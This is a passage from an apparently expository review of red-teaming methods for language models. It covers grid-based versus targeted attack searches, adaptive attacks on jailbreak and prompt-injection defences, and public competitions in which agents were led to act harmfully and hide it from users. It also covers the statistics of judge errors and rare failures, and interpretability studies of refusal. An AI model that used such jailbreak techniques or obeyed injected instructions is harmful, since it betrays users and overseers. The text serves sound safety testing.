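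Wei and colleagues also removed a separate rule requiring prompts to differ from one another. The total fell to 39, the number of categories to four, and the number of previously undocumented weaknesses from 12 to 6. Variety and coverage evidently support each other here, at least with a budget of 1,000 prompts. Doubling that budget added only two weaknesses.

A small test that gave attackers equal total time instead of equal queries had a similar result. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one optimised attacker found five real attacks on an AI agent in 180 seconds, all of the same type. Three simple attackers with 60 seconds each found three attacks of two types, and a single simple attacker found none in 180 seconds. With so few attacks, this result is more an illustration than evidence.

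### Why human testers crowd into the same areas

Human testers' attacks tend to cluster too, and *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. Testers who can attack whatever they like gravitate to weaknesses they already know or can exploit easily, and paying them for harms that are easy to recognise strengthens this tendency. Their attacks also reflect their own experience, so similar people are likely to overlook similar things. Hiring more testers is expensive and may not work, because the newcomers can exploit the same weaknesses as everyone else.

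The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, therefore assigned testers to areas. A program wrote each tester's instructions by filling in a template with random values for which rule of a safety policy to break, how aggressively to attack, and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, by race, gender or both. The tester chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each. They were paid for their time rather than for successful attacks, so they had no reason to favour easy targets.

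The researchers compared a sample of these conversations with samples from two earlier exercises that had given testers more freedom, one run by Anthropic and one held at the hacker conference DEF CON. A clustering program sorted all the conversations into 20 topics. The assignments clearly steered people, since the two topics about racism and about racial or gender bias contained 42% of the STAR conversations but only 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of those from DEF CON.

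STAR did not spread testers across more topics overall. Applying the effective-number formula to the published counts gives about 10 topics for STAR, 11 for Anthropic and 13 for DEF CON. The comparison is crude because some of the DEF CON topics, such as mathematics, have little to do with serious harm. But the result fits Weidinger and colleagues' description of their method as a way to control where testers look. Within the area they chose, attacks were fairly evenly spread across combinations of race and gender, except for a few groups for which they could not recruit enough people.

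This even spread made it possible to see that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-White women than its results for race and gender separately would predict. A tester hunting for single failures could easily have found an offensive reply about one of these groups, but could not have shown that such replies were more common there without comparable numbers of attempts targeting the other groups.

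Matching testers to harms helped more with judging replies than with attacking the model. Testers who tried to elicit hate speech about their own group succeeded about as often as outsiders. But people from the targeted group judged that the model broke the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. A test can therefore miss part of a weakness because of who judges the replies, even if its attacks cover every cell.

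The earlier exercises used different models, people and rules from *STAR*, so the assignments may not explain all the differences. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that detailed instructions may hinder specialists, and suggest giving them the assigned values as starting points instead.

Later work supports parts of this account. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that face stereotyping made 82 attempts to get harmful replies from a model, and 52 (63%) succeeded. But each person made only about four attempts in 45 minutes, so the whole group could not have tried every cell of a 154-cell grid once. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described a team that already divides up the work by assigning areas for simulated attacks every day. The people in that study made little use of automated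 tools, and many distrusted them.

### How instructions change the results

When testers are assigned areas, the wording of the assignment can also affect what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some testers received only a request to make the model behave badly, while others received a list of harm categories with a definition for each.

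The researchers then took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. They also varied how precisely the instructions named the harm, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried each prompt on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category, and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. These averages combine opposite trends. As the instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy, but for psychological harm it dipped and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the best-guarded target, success on physical harm fell from 13.9% with a broad instruction to 5.3% with a specific one, probably because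 an explicit request for something dangerous is easy to recognise. A tester could take the lower rate as evidence that the model is safe in this area, although vaguer instructions would have produced more failures.

Overall, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as the factor of 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that testers should publish their instructions or at least describe them. Their experiment is good evidence that instructions matter. It is only indirect evidence about how widely human testers would search, because it measured success rates rather than the number of distinct weaknesses, and its attackers were not people.

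### When a skilled attacker adapts

The strongest evidence for a determined hunt for single failures comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the success rate above 90% for most of them.

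The gap comes largely from the tests the developers had used. Many had relied on fixed collections of attacks that worked on earlier models, or on automated attackers that had small budgets and did not take the defence into account. A grid does not solve this problem unless its cells contain attacks strong enough to reveal a weakness. A developer could put an old attack in every cell, report 100% coverage (tested) and almost 0% coverage (found vulnerable), and still have a defence that fails against anyone who studies it.

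Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and ran it with plenty of computing power. Their figures therefore show what a capable and persistent attacker can achieve, which is what a security test should establish, but not how often ordinary attackers would succeed. They also provide little information about breadth, because the researchers needed only one working technique per scenario.

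The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of the difference arose because the search had a single run per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two were less successful than the search. A varied group can find failures that its individual members miss, even when nobody coordinates it.

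The automated search in this comparison was a version of MAP-Elites, with an archive that sorted attacks by length and variety. The researchers used it to reach one goal at a time rather than to map a range of weaknesses, and found that the choice of search algorithm made little difference. An archive can also help a search for a single success, because it preserves alternatives for when the leading attack stops improving.

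People may since have lost their lead. OpenAI's tests used different targets and rules, but in them its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded far more often than human attackers did.

### Low success rates and wide weaknesses in public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at least one attack worked in 35% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model.

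Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 0.5% succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. If participants had divided their attempts equally and every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success. The successes were therefore concentrated, either because the model was weaker in some scenarios or because people tried harder there. We can't tell which from the data, because participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a small number of skilled people had a large influence. An equal number of attempts per scenario would have helped separate the two explanations.

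The contest's search for individual successes also turned up a weakness that a predefined grid might have missed. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers recognised the breadth of this weakness only afterwards, when they systematically compared all the successful attacks and grouped them by similarity.

These rates are specific to the contest. Attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which made their task easier than it usually is in practice. They also had only one message, so the results do not cover attacks that build up over several turns.

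### Dividing the work

The two approaches suit different decisions. A developer who wants to know whether a new model version is weaker than the last one, or which area needs more training, should test both versions on the same grid with the same number of attempts. Public competitions are poor at this because participants decide where to spend their effort. To learn whether a particular safeguard will withstand a serious attacker, the developer should let people or automated attackers study that safeguard and concentrate on it. A single successful attack shows that it can be broken, even if most cells in the grid remain empty.

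Most developers need to make both kinds of decision, and a broad automated search is a sensible first step because each attempt costs little. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on the same challenges and found that automation generally did better, especially on tasks that called for systematic exploration. People sometimes did better on tasks that needed a creative idea. Human testers, whose time costs more, can then focus on cells where the harm would be severe but the automated search found little, since a weak attacker can miss vulnerabilities there. If they succeed with a technique that fits no existing category, the developer can add it to the grid and try it against every other kind of harm.

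## How can a fluke be told from a pattern?

A test result can be a fluke because the judge mistook acceptable behavior for misbehavior, or because the model misbehaved only by chance or through an accident of wording. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Technology Coalition, an industry group, recommends testing on a large enough scale to tell systemic weaknesses from outliers. It also points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million.

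Testers can work out what kind of result they have by changing one thing at a time:

| Check | If the failure recurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same input | It is repeatable, and testers can estimate its rate | It is rare, or the first verdict was wrong |
| Have someone else judge the replies | The model really did misbehave | The finding was a judging error |
| Reword the prompt | The technique matters more than the exact words | The weakness may depend on one phrasing |
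| Keep the technique, change the harmful request | The technique works for several harms | The jailbreak may be narrow |
| Keep the request, change the technique | The model guards poorly against this harm | The weakness depends on the original technique |
| Change the language, setting or model version | The weakness extends over settings | It may exist only where the testers found it |

Suppose a team tests a new model on a grid of five techniques and four risk categories, with 50 attempts per cell. In the cell for role-play and fraud, an automated judge flags one reply, which appears to contain a phishing email.

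### Repeating the same input

The testers first send the same prompt 50 more times, and the judge flags nine of the replies (18%). The result is clearly repeatable, but the testers can't yet say precisely how often it happens. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests, runs from about 10% to 31%.

If the judge had flagged none of the 50 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, because a prompt with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of producing no failures in 50 attempts. More generally, after *n* attempts without a failure,

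upper limit of the true rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Testers need about 300 attempts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

An attacker can reliably exploit even a rare failure by trying many times. An attack that works one time in 1,000 has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. A person typing prompts by hand would probably give up, but a program could keep going if it can recognise a success and the company doesn't block the account first.

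Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measure both how reliably an attack prompt works and how well it works at best. They collected ten replies to each of 10,329 prompts from each of 20 models and scored every reply from 0 to 1. They use the average of the ten scores to measure reliability and the highest score to measure the best result. A prompt that succeeds completely once and fails nine times has an average of 0.1 and a highest score of 1, so a tester who looks only at the highest score can't tell it from a prompt that works every time.

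Repeating an input is informative only if the replies can vary. With randomness turned off, a model may give nearly the same reply 50 times, which provides little more evidence than a single attempt.

### Judging the output again

Two people now read all 50 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. They confirm seven of the nine flagged replies and find nothing harmful in the other 41, so the rate falls to 14%. If they had rejected all nine, the testers could have stopped there.

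A judge's errors add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If the model is safe in a cell, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. In a grid of 20 safe cells, about 8 would look vulnerable. The single flagged reply at the start of the example was therefore weak evidence.

Errors also distort success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as

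measured rate = *c* × true rate + *w* × (1 − true rate),

where *c* is the share of real successes that the judge catches and *w* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples, attacks on two models both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors lean towards "harmful" for one model and "harmless" for the other. Testers should therefore check a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

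*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* suggests correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Its purpose-built classifier had a precision of 83.5%. But precision depends on how common real successes are, and almost half the replies in that sample were harmful. The paper's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of replies were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would report a success rate of about 17%, and the correction would lower it only to 14%. Solving Chouldechova and colleagues' equation for the true rate would give the correct 1%. This is a good reason to publish the rate of false flags separately, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) does for six judging methods.

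Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%), although its text gives 22% as the share of harmless replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automated judges did only slightly better than guessing. The cases were difficult because the researchers had excluded every reply the first judge marked safe, including most plain refusals. The judges would do better on an ordinary mix of replies, but reported findings come from the difficult cases.

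Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, five would give a 71% chance that at least one was real, and ten would give 92%. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on large numbers of attempts, and it had the lowest rate after they corrected for judging errors.

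Adding more automated judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. For some requests, Schwinn and colleagues' judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but a test with fewer requests covers fewer harms. People therefore need to check at least a sample and read whole replies. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a polite refusal at the start of a harmful reply often fooled general chat models, and it misled a human reader in 2 of 80 cases.

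### Why rewordings are not independent evidence

The testers next write 20 rewordings of the prompt and try each one ten times. Human reviewers confirm harmful replies in 24 of the 200 attempts (12%), spread across 14 rewordings, so the weakness doesn't depend on one phrase. If only the original wording had worked, the weakness would have been a fluke of phrasing, though anyone could still have exploited it by copying the prompt.

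These 200 attempts are worth fewer than 200 independent ones, because attempts with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction is

effective number of attempts = total attempts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of attempts per wording and *r* is the correlation between attempts that share a wording, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With *r* at 0.2, the 200 attempts are worth about 71, and the margin of error around the 12% grows from 4.5 to 7.6 percentage points. With *r* at 1, they are worth only 20.

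Even the 20 rewordings all come from a single prompt. To learn whether role-play works in general, the testers would need role-play prompts that different people wrote from scratch. Counts of successes in public contests have the same problem because they can include many versions of one attack, such as the 63 near-identical ones by one participant in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

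### Changing the request, the technique and the setting

The testers then carry out the remaining checks, and people confirm every result:

| What the testers change | Confirmed harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Role-play with other fraud requests | 13 of 100 |
| Role-play with cyberattack requests | 1 of 100 |
| Role-play with harassment requests | 0 of 100 |
| Role-play with privacy violations | 0 of 100 |
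| Phishing email requested with false authority | 11 of 100 |
| Phishing email requested with three other techniques | 1 of 300 |
| Phishing email requested plainly | 0 of 100 |
| Original prompt in French | 6 of 50 |
| Original prompt to an agent with access to email | 8 of 50 |
| Original prompt to the next model version | 1 of 50 |

Role-play seems to work mainly for fraud, although 0 successes in 100 attempts at harassment or privacy violations would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Different harms may also need different standards of judgement. In *SceneJailEval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set separate criteria for each of 14 kinds of harm, because factual accuracy matters when a reply helps with a violent crime but has little to do with whether a reply is hate speech. A judge that looks for accurate, useful instructions might miss harassment and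 record those replies as safe.

The plain request is a control. If it had worked as often as the role-play version, role-play would have made no difference, and the problem would have been that the model doesn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails. Instead, the plain request fails and two techniques work, so a developer who blocked only role-play would leave the model open to the other.

The rates in French and for the agent are close to the original 7 in 50, so the weakness extends to both settings. The fall from 7 to 1 in the next model version suggests a fix but doesn't establish one. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. If the same rates held over 200 attempts on each version, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

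If a prompt that worked on one model also works on a similar model, that adds less evidence of a general weakness than a success on a very different model would. Angell and colleagues compared how 20 openly available models represent 10,000 harmless prompts internally. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model tended to work on similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The researchers also trained some models to imitate others' replies to harmless requests. Jailbreaks then transferred better, which is evidence that the similarity itself matters.

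### Testing many cells at once

The more cells a grid has, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm by chance. If each of 20 safe cells has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of cells, which here gives 0.25% per cell.

Suppose again that the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and that each cell gets 50 attempts. A safe cell has a 1.4% chance of three or more flags and a 0.16% chance of four or more. Three flags would be convincing if the testers had planned to examine only that cell, but they need four in a 20-cell grid and five in a 154-cell grid. Requiring more flags also means missing more real weaknesses. A cell where attacks truly succeed 5% of the time would get four flags only about a third of the time.

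The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells that the testers report, instead of trying to avoid even one. For each cell, the testers calculate how likely its result, or a more extreme one, would be if the cell were safe. They rank the cells from the lowest probability to the highest and find the last rank *k* at which

probability ≤ 5% × *k* ÷ number of cells.

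They then report every cell up to that rank. This works well for choosing which cells to investigate further, while Bonferroni is better when each false alarm would have serious consequences.

The follow-up should use fresh attempts, because the cells that look worst in the first round look that way partly through bad luck, and their rates usually fall in the second. It should also use a different judge. If the testers counted any flag as a success and kept the judge with the 1% error rate, about three of the eight falsely flagged cells would be flagged again.

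### What survived in the HackAgent study

Franco used HackAgent, an open-source testing tool, for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first released in June 2026 and later extended to Claude Fable 5.1. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of technique: tree search, iterative rewriting, persuasion and fixed disguises. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with all four, though the rewriting attacks covered only some of the requests. Franco tested Fable 5.1 with only tree search and persuasion.

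The first automated scorer flagged 6,840 attempts as successful. At least four of the five judge models confirmed 3,217 of these (47%): 1,315 against Opus 4.8, 620 against Fable 5 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1.

The lowest survival rate, 15.5%, came from iterative rewriting against Opus 4.8. The published figures imply that this campaign produced about half of all rejected successes. For each request, the attack could run up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, for a total of 96 replies, and it stopped when the scorer reported a success. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would have a 62% chance of flagging at least one of 96 harmless replies. Repeated attempts may therefore explain many of the rejections, although the study doesn't test this.

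The result also depends on how many judges must agree that an attempt succeeded. The strictest of the five judges upheld 20.0% of the flagged attempts and the most lenient upheld 66.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 had the highest when at least three were required. It is therefore safer to conclude that Fable 5 is the most robust of the three than to rank the other two.

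The table combines tree search and persuasion. Each figure is the share of attempts that the panel confirmed as jailbreaks.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, hate and harassment | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
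| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent or culturally offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Advice and psychological manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Every category contains confirmed jailbreaks of every model, so if one success is enough to count, coverage (found vulnerable) is 100% for all three, although their rates differ. In cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 had 134 confirmed jailbreaks and Fable 5 had 4, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. In child safety, the two Fable models had 77 and 75, so neither is clearly safer there. According to the study's text, Fable 5 was the most robust model in nine of the ten categories, but the study's counts support only eight. In information and politics, Opus 4.8 had 37 confirmed jailbreaks and Fable 5 had 41, another gap that could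 easily be luck.

Even an attack that never succeeds in testing may have a true success rate above zero. Persuasion never succeeded against Fable 5 on about 725 cybersecurity requests, but its true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from empty replies. It returned no text in 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty reply is harmless, so the lower overall rate is a real benefit, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists when it answers. Among answered prompts, persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%) or Fable 5.1 (9.5%).

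The study is good evidence that the models' weaknesses extend across many kinds of harm, because the successes involve thousands of different requests and were confirmed in a second round of judging. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably any single prompt works, since the published results don't include repeat runs of the successful prompts. The panel reviewed only what the first scorer had flagged, so it couldn't recover successes that the scorer had missed. Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand.

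### Do different jailbreaks share a cause inside the model?

In the invented example, role-play and false authority both produced phishing emails. If both exploit the same fault inside the model, the testers have found one weakness and two ways to trigger it. If they exploit different faults, fixing one might not fix the other.

Researchers can investigate this in openly available models, where they can read the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. They look for patterns in those numbers, called directions, that correspond to a concept. A common method gives

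refusal direction = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts.

They can then measure how strongly a prompt activates the direction, and add or remove it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Some results suggest that different types of jailbreak share a cause. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, calculated a direction for each type by comparing the model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They subtracted one type's direction while the model processed successful jailbreaks of various types. Whichever direction they subtracted, on average fewer than 15% of those jailbreaks still worked, and usually fewer than 5%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left between 57% and 71% working. The types therefore have something in common, but it may be fairly superficial.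 Each direction captures the difference between a disguised request and a plain one, so subtracting it may just make the request look plain again.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing a single refusal direction made four models comply with many harmful requests. Six different jailbreaks all weakened this direction, by up to 83%. They conclude that the attacks exploit a single point of failure. However, almost any successful jailbreak might be expected to weaken the internal signal for refusal, so this shared effect does not rule out different causes earlier on.

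*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated refusal from the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Three attack techniques, examined in two models, each left a different pattern as the model read the prompt. With role-play, the model recognised the harm but the refusal signal was weak. With iterative rewriting, the recognition of harm was weak. With requests disguised as computer code, both signals were weak. The directions for harm and refusal were also distinct in models from five families, although the detailed comparison of attacks covered only two models.

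The two 2026 papers appear to disagree about iterative rewriting. Coalson and Hong found that it weakened the refusal direction, while Chua and colleagues found that the refusal signal stayed active. This may be because Coalson and Hong averaged over all the layers, whereas Chua and colleagues' main comparison used one late layer, where harm and refusal are easiest to tell apart. The choice of layers can therefore affect whether two jailbreaks seem to share a cause.

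Other evidence also suggests several causes. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were usually right at least 70% of the time on methods they had trained on. When one method was held out of training, average accuracy on it was typically below 70% and often no better than guessing. If all the methods worked the same way, the classifiers should have been more accurate on the held-out method, though they may also have learned superficial features of the prompts. *TERM* (2026) plots one model's internal activity and shows jailbreaks spread over several regions, some of them overlapping with harmless prompts. The paper presents these plots as illustrations, not measurements.

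*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues for explaining each jailbreak separately, because the same technique may work for different reasons on different harms. Its method replaces small parts of a successful jailbreak's activations with those from the plain request, one at a time, until the model refuses. In a Llama model, this took six changes on average. Researchers could use the method to compare jailbreaks. Two prompts that needed the same changes would probably exploit the same weakness, while two with no changes in common would probably exploit different ones.

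Such comparisons need experiments that alter the model's internal activity, because similar activity alone can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that removing the internal features most active during successful attacks completely failed to stop them. Those features may have accompanied the attacks without causing them, or other features may have taken over their role. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that a classifier can recognise jailbreaks from internal patterns in several families of models, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the classifier could be recognising each type of jailbreak by a different pattern.

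Together, these studies suggest that many jailbreaks interfere with refusal, though in more than one way. The studies examined openly available models, many with only about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run the same experiments on closed models such as Claude Fable 5.1.

With a closed model, testers can at least compare which requests each technique works on. Suppose they try two techniques on the same 100 requests, and each works on 10. If the successes were unrelated, the techniques would share one on average. If they share eight, a common weakness is more likely. But some requests are easier than others whatever the technique, because the harm is milder or harder to recognise. The testers should therefore also check whether a very different third technique works on the same eight.

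## What can a test say about the weaknesses it did not find?

Testers who have confirmed a set of weaknesses still don't know how many they missed. Ecologists surveying a forest have the same problem. They catch and identify as many insects as they can, then estimate how many other species live there, using formulas that ecologists have developed over decades. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these formulas to software testing, where the "species" are different behaviours of a program. For a language model, the species could be techniques that get past its safeguards.

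### Estimating unseen species

The formulas rely on rare finds, because an ecologist is bound to catch the common species and learns almost nothing from them about what is missing. An ecologist who has caught every known species dozens of times probably has few left to discover, but if many species have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up yet.

The Good-Turing estimate is the chance that the next find belongs to a new species:

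chance of a new species ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the total number of finds. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for the formula, but Good later forgot the details. One way to see why it works is to imagine the finds in random order. The last one is new only if its species appears nowhere else in the sample, and that is true of *f*₁ of the *n* finds.

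The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of species:

total species ≥ species seen + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂),

where *f*₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. (The full version multiplies the last term by (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, which hardly matters in a large sample.) The result is a lower limit. It is close to the true total if the rarest species are about equally common, and too low if some are much rarer than others.

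Suppose a red team collects 400 successful attacks on a model, labels each with its main technique, and finds 30 techniques. Eight of them appear once and four appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is 8 ÷ 400, or 2%. The Chao1 estimate of the total is 30 + 64 ÷ 8 = 38 techniques, so the team has probably missed at least eight.

These figures can help the team decide whether to continue. The team can expect to need about 50 more successes to find a new technique, which means about 500 more attempts if one in ten succeeds. A related formula in Böhme's paper predicts that another 400 successes would reveal about five of the eight missing techniques.

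### How much depends on luck

The estimate of 38 depends on only 12 rare techniques, eight seen once and four seen twice. If one of the eight had been seen a second time, Chao1 would give 35. If two of the four had been seen a third time, it would give 46.

The Good-Turing estimate is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a margin of error that holds however common or rare the species are. For 400 independent finds, that margin is about 26 percentage points, so with an estimate of 2%, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a new technique is below about 28%. The typical error for a sample of this size is under 5 points, which is still large next to 2%.

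A better formula would help only a little. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) works out the exact correction that Good-Turing leaves out. In this example, the correction's first term would lower the estimate by only 0.005 percentage points, so nearly all the error comes from random variation in the sample. Lee and Böhme also used a computer search to find better formulas for particular samples. The average squared error of these formulas was about 80% of Good-Turing's, which makes their typical error about a tenth smaller.

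*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a way to warn users when an estimate is fragile. One version of its measure is the share of observed species that appeared only once, which is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%, for the red team. The paper also offers a correction that moves an estimate towards 50%, the least committed value, and moves it further when the sample is more fragile. With the paper's settings, the red team's 2% would become about 2.1%.

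The paper's own example uses a much smaller sample. The researchers asked a language model the same question 15 times and sorted the answers into six meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer would have a new meaning was 20%, and the correction raised it to 20.4%. Both were close to the assumed true value of 21%. Chao1 gives a lower limit, which can be far too low when many rare possibilities remain. Here it estimated about two unseen meanings, but the researchers had assumed 21, each with a 1% chance of appearing.

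In 360 experiments on artificial data and text collections, the correction helped most with small samples in which many species appeared only once. On the artificial data, it estimated the chance of a new species about as well as plain Good-Turing did. The fragility measure therefore looks more useful for identifying fragile estimates than the correction does for improving them.

### How well the formulas work for software

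Böhme tested the formulas with AFL, a fuzzer (a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software). Each input counts as one find, and its species is the path it takes through the software's code.

In one test on an image-processing library, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours and found 4,944 paths. It had taken 447 of them only once and 70 twice, so by the Chao1 estimate it had found 78% of the paths. After 24 hours, the number taken only once had fallen to 95 and the number taken twice to 42, and the estimate had risen to 98%. AFL found about 150 more paths in the second 12 hours, but a tester couldn't have judged from that alone whether it was nearly finished.

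The estimate was wrong in both directions during this test. After about six hours, discoveries seemed to be levelling off near 3,000 paths, and then they rose suddenly. At 12 hours, Chao1 implied a total of about 6,400, but after a week AFL had found 5,392 and was finding almost nothing new. Chao1 is meant to give a lower limit, yet its figure was about 18% too high. The formula assumes that inputs are drawn at random with fixed odds, but AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further variations on it, so one lucky input can lead to many new paths at once.

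Böhme then ran AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run. The average estimate of the total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two. Böhme treated the estimate at 100 hours as the true total, so these results show how soon the estimates settled but not whether they were accurate. One program provides better evidence of accuracy. After 100 hours, AFL had found an estimated 66% of that program's paths. When Böhme continued those runs to 800 hours, the average number of paths found rose from about 7,700 to about 10,800.

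The Good-Turing estimate can also put an upper limit on the risk from bugs that a test did not find. If no input has crashed the program so far, any input that does will count as a new species, so the next input is no more likely to cause a crash than to reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the limit applies only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. A red team that used a weak automated attacker could not apply its 2% estimate to a stronger one such as GPT-Red.

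### Why attacks on language models fit the assumptions badly

Red teams rarely draw attacks at random, and many automated attackers mostly vary what already works. Suppose the red team's program rewords each of its 400 successful attacks once, and every reworded copy works. The team now has 800 successes, and no technique appears only once. Good-Turing gives a 0% chance of a new technique, and Chao1 gives a total of 30 techniques. Both results imply that nothing is left to find, even though the model hasn't changed.

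An archive that keeps only one attack per technique causes the opposite error. All 30 techniques would appear once, so Good-Turing would put the chance of a new one at 100%, and the version of Chao1 for samples with nothing seen twice would give a total of more than 400. Testers who want to use the formulas need to log every success, including repeats. Even a full log is unsuitable if the search is designed to try a different technique each time. Böhme excludes such searches because they cannot find the same species twice.

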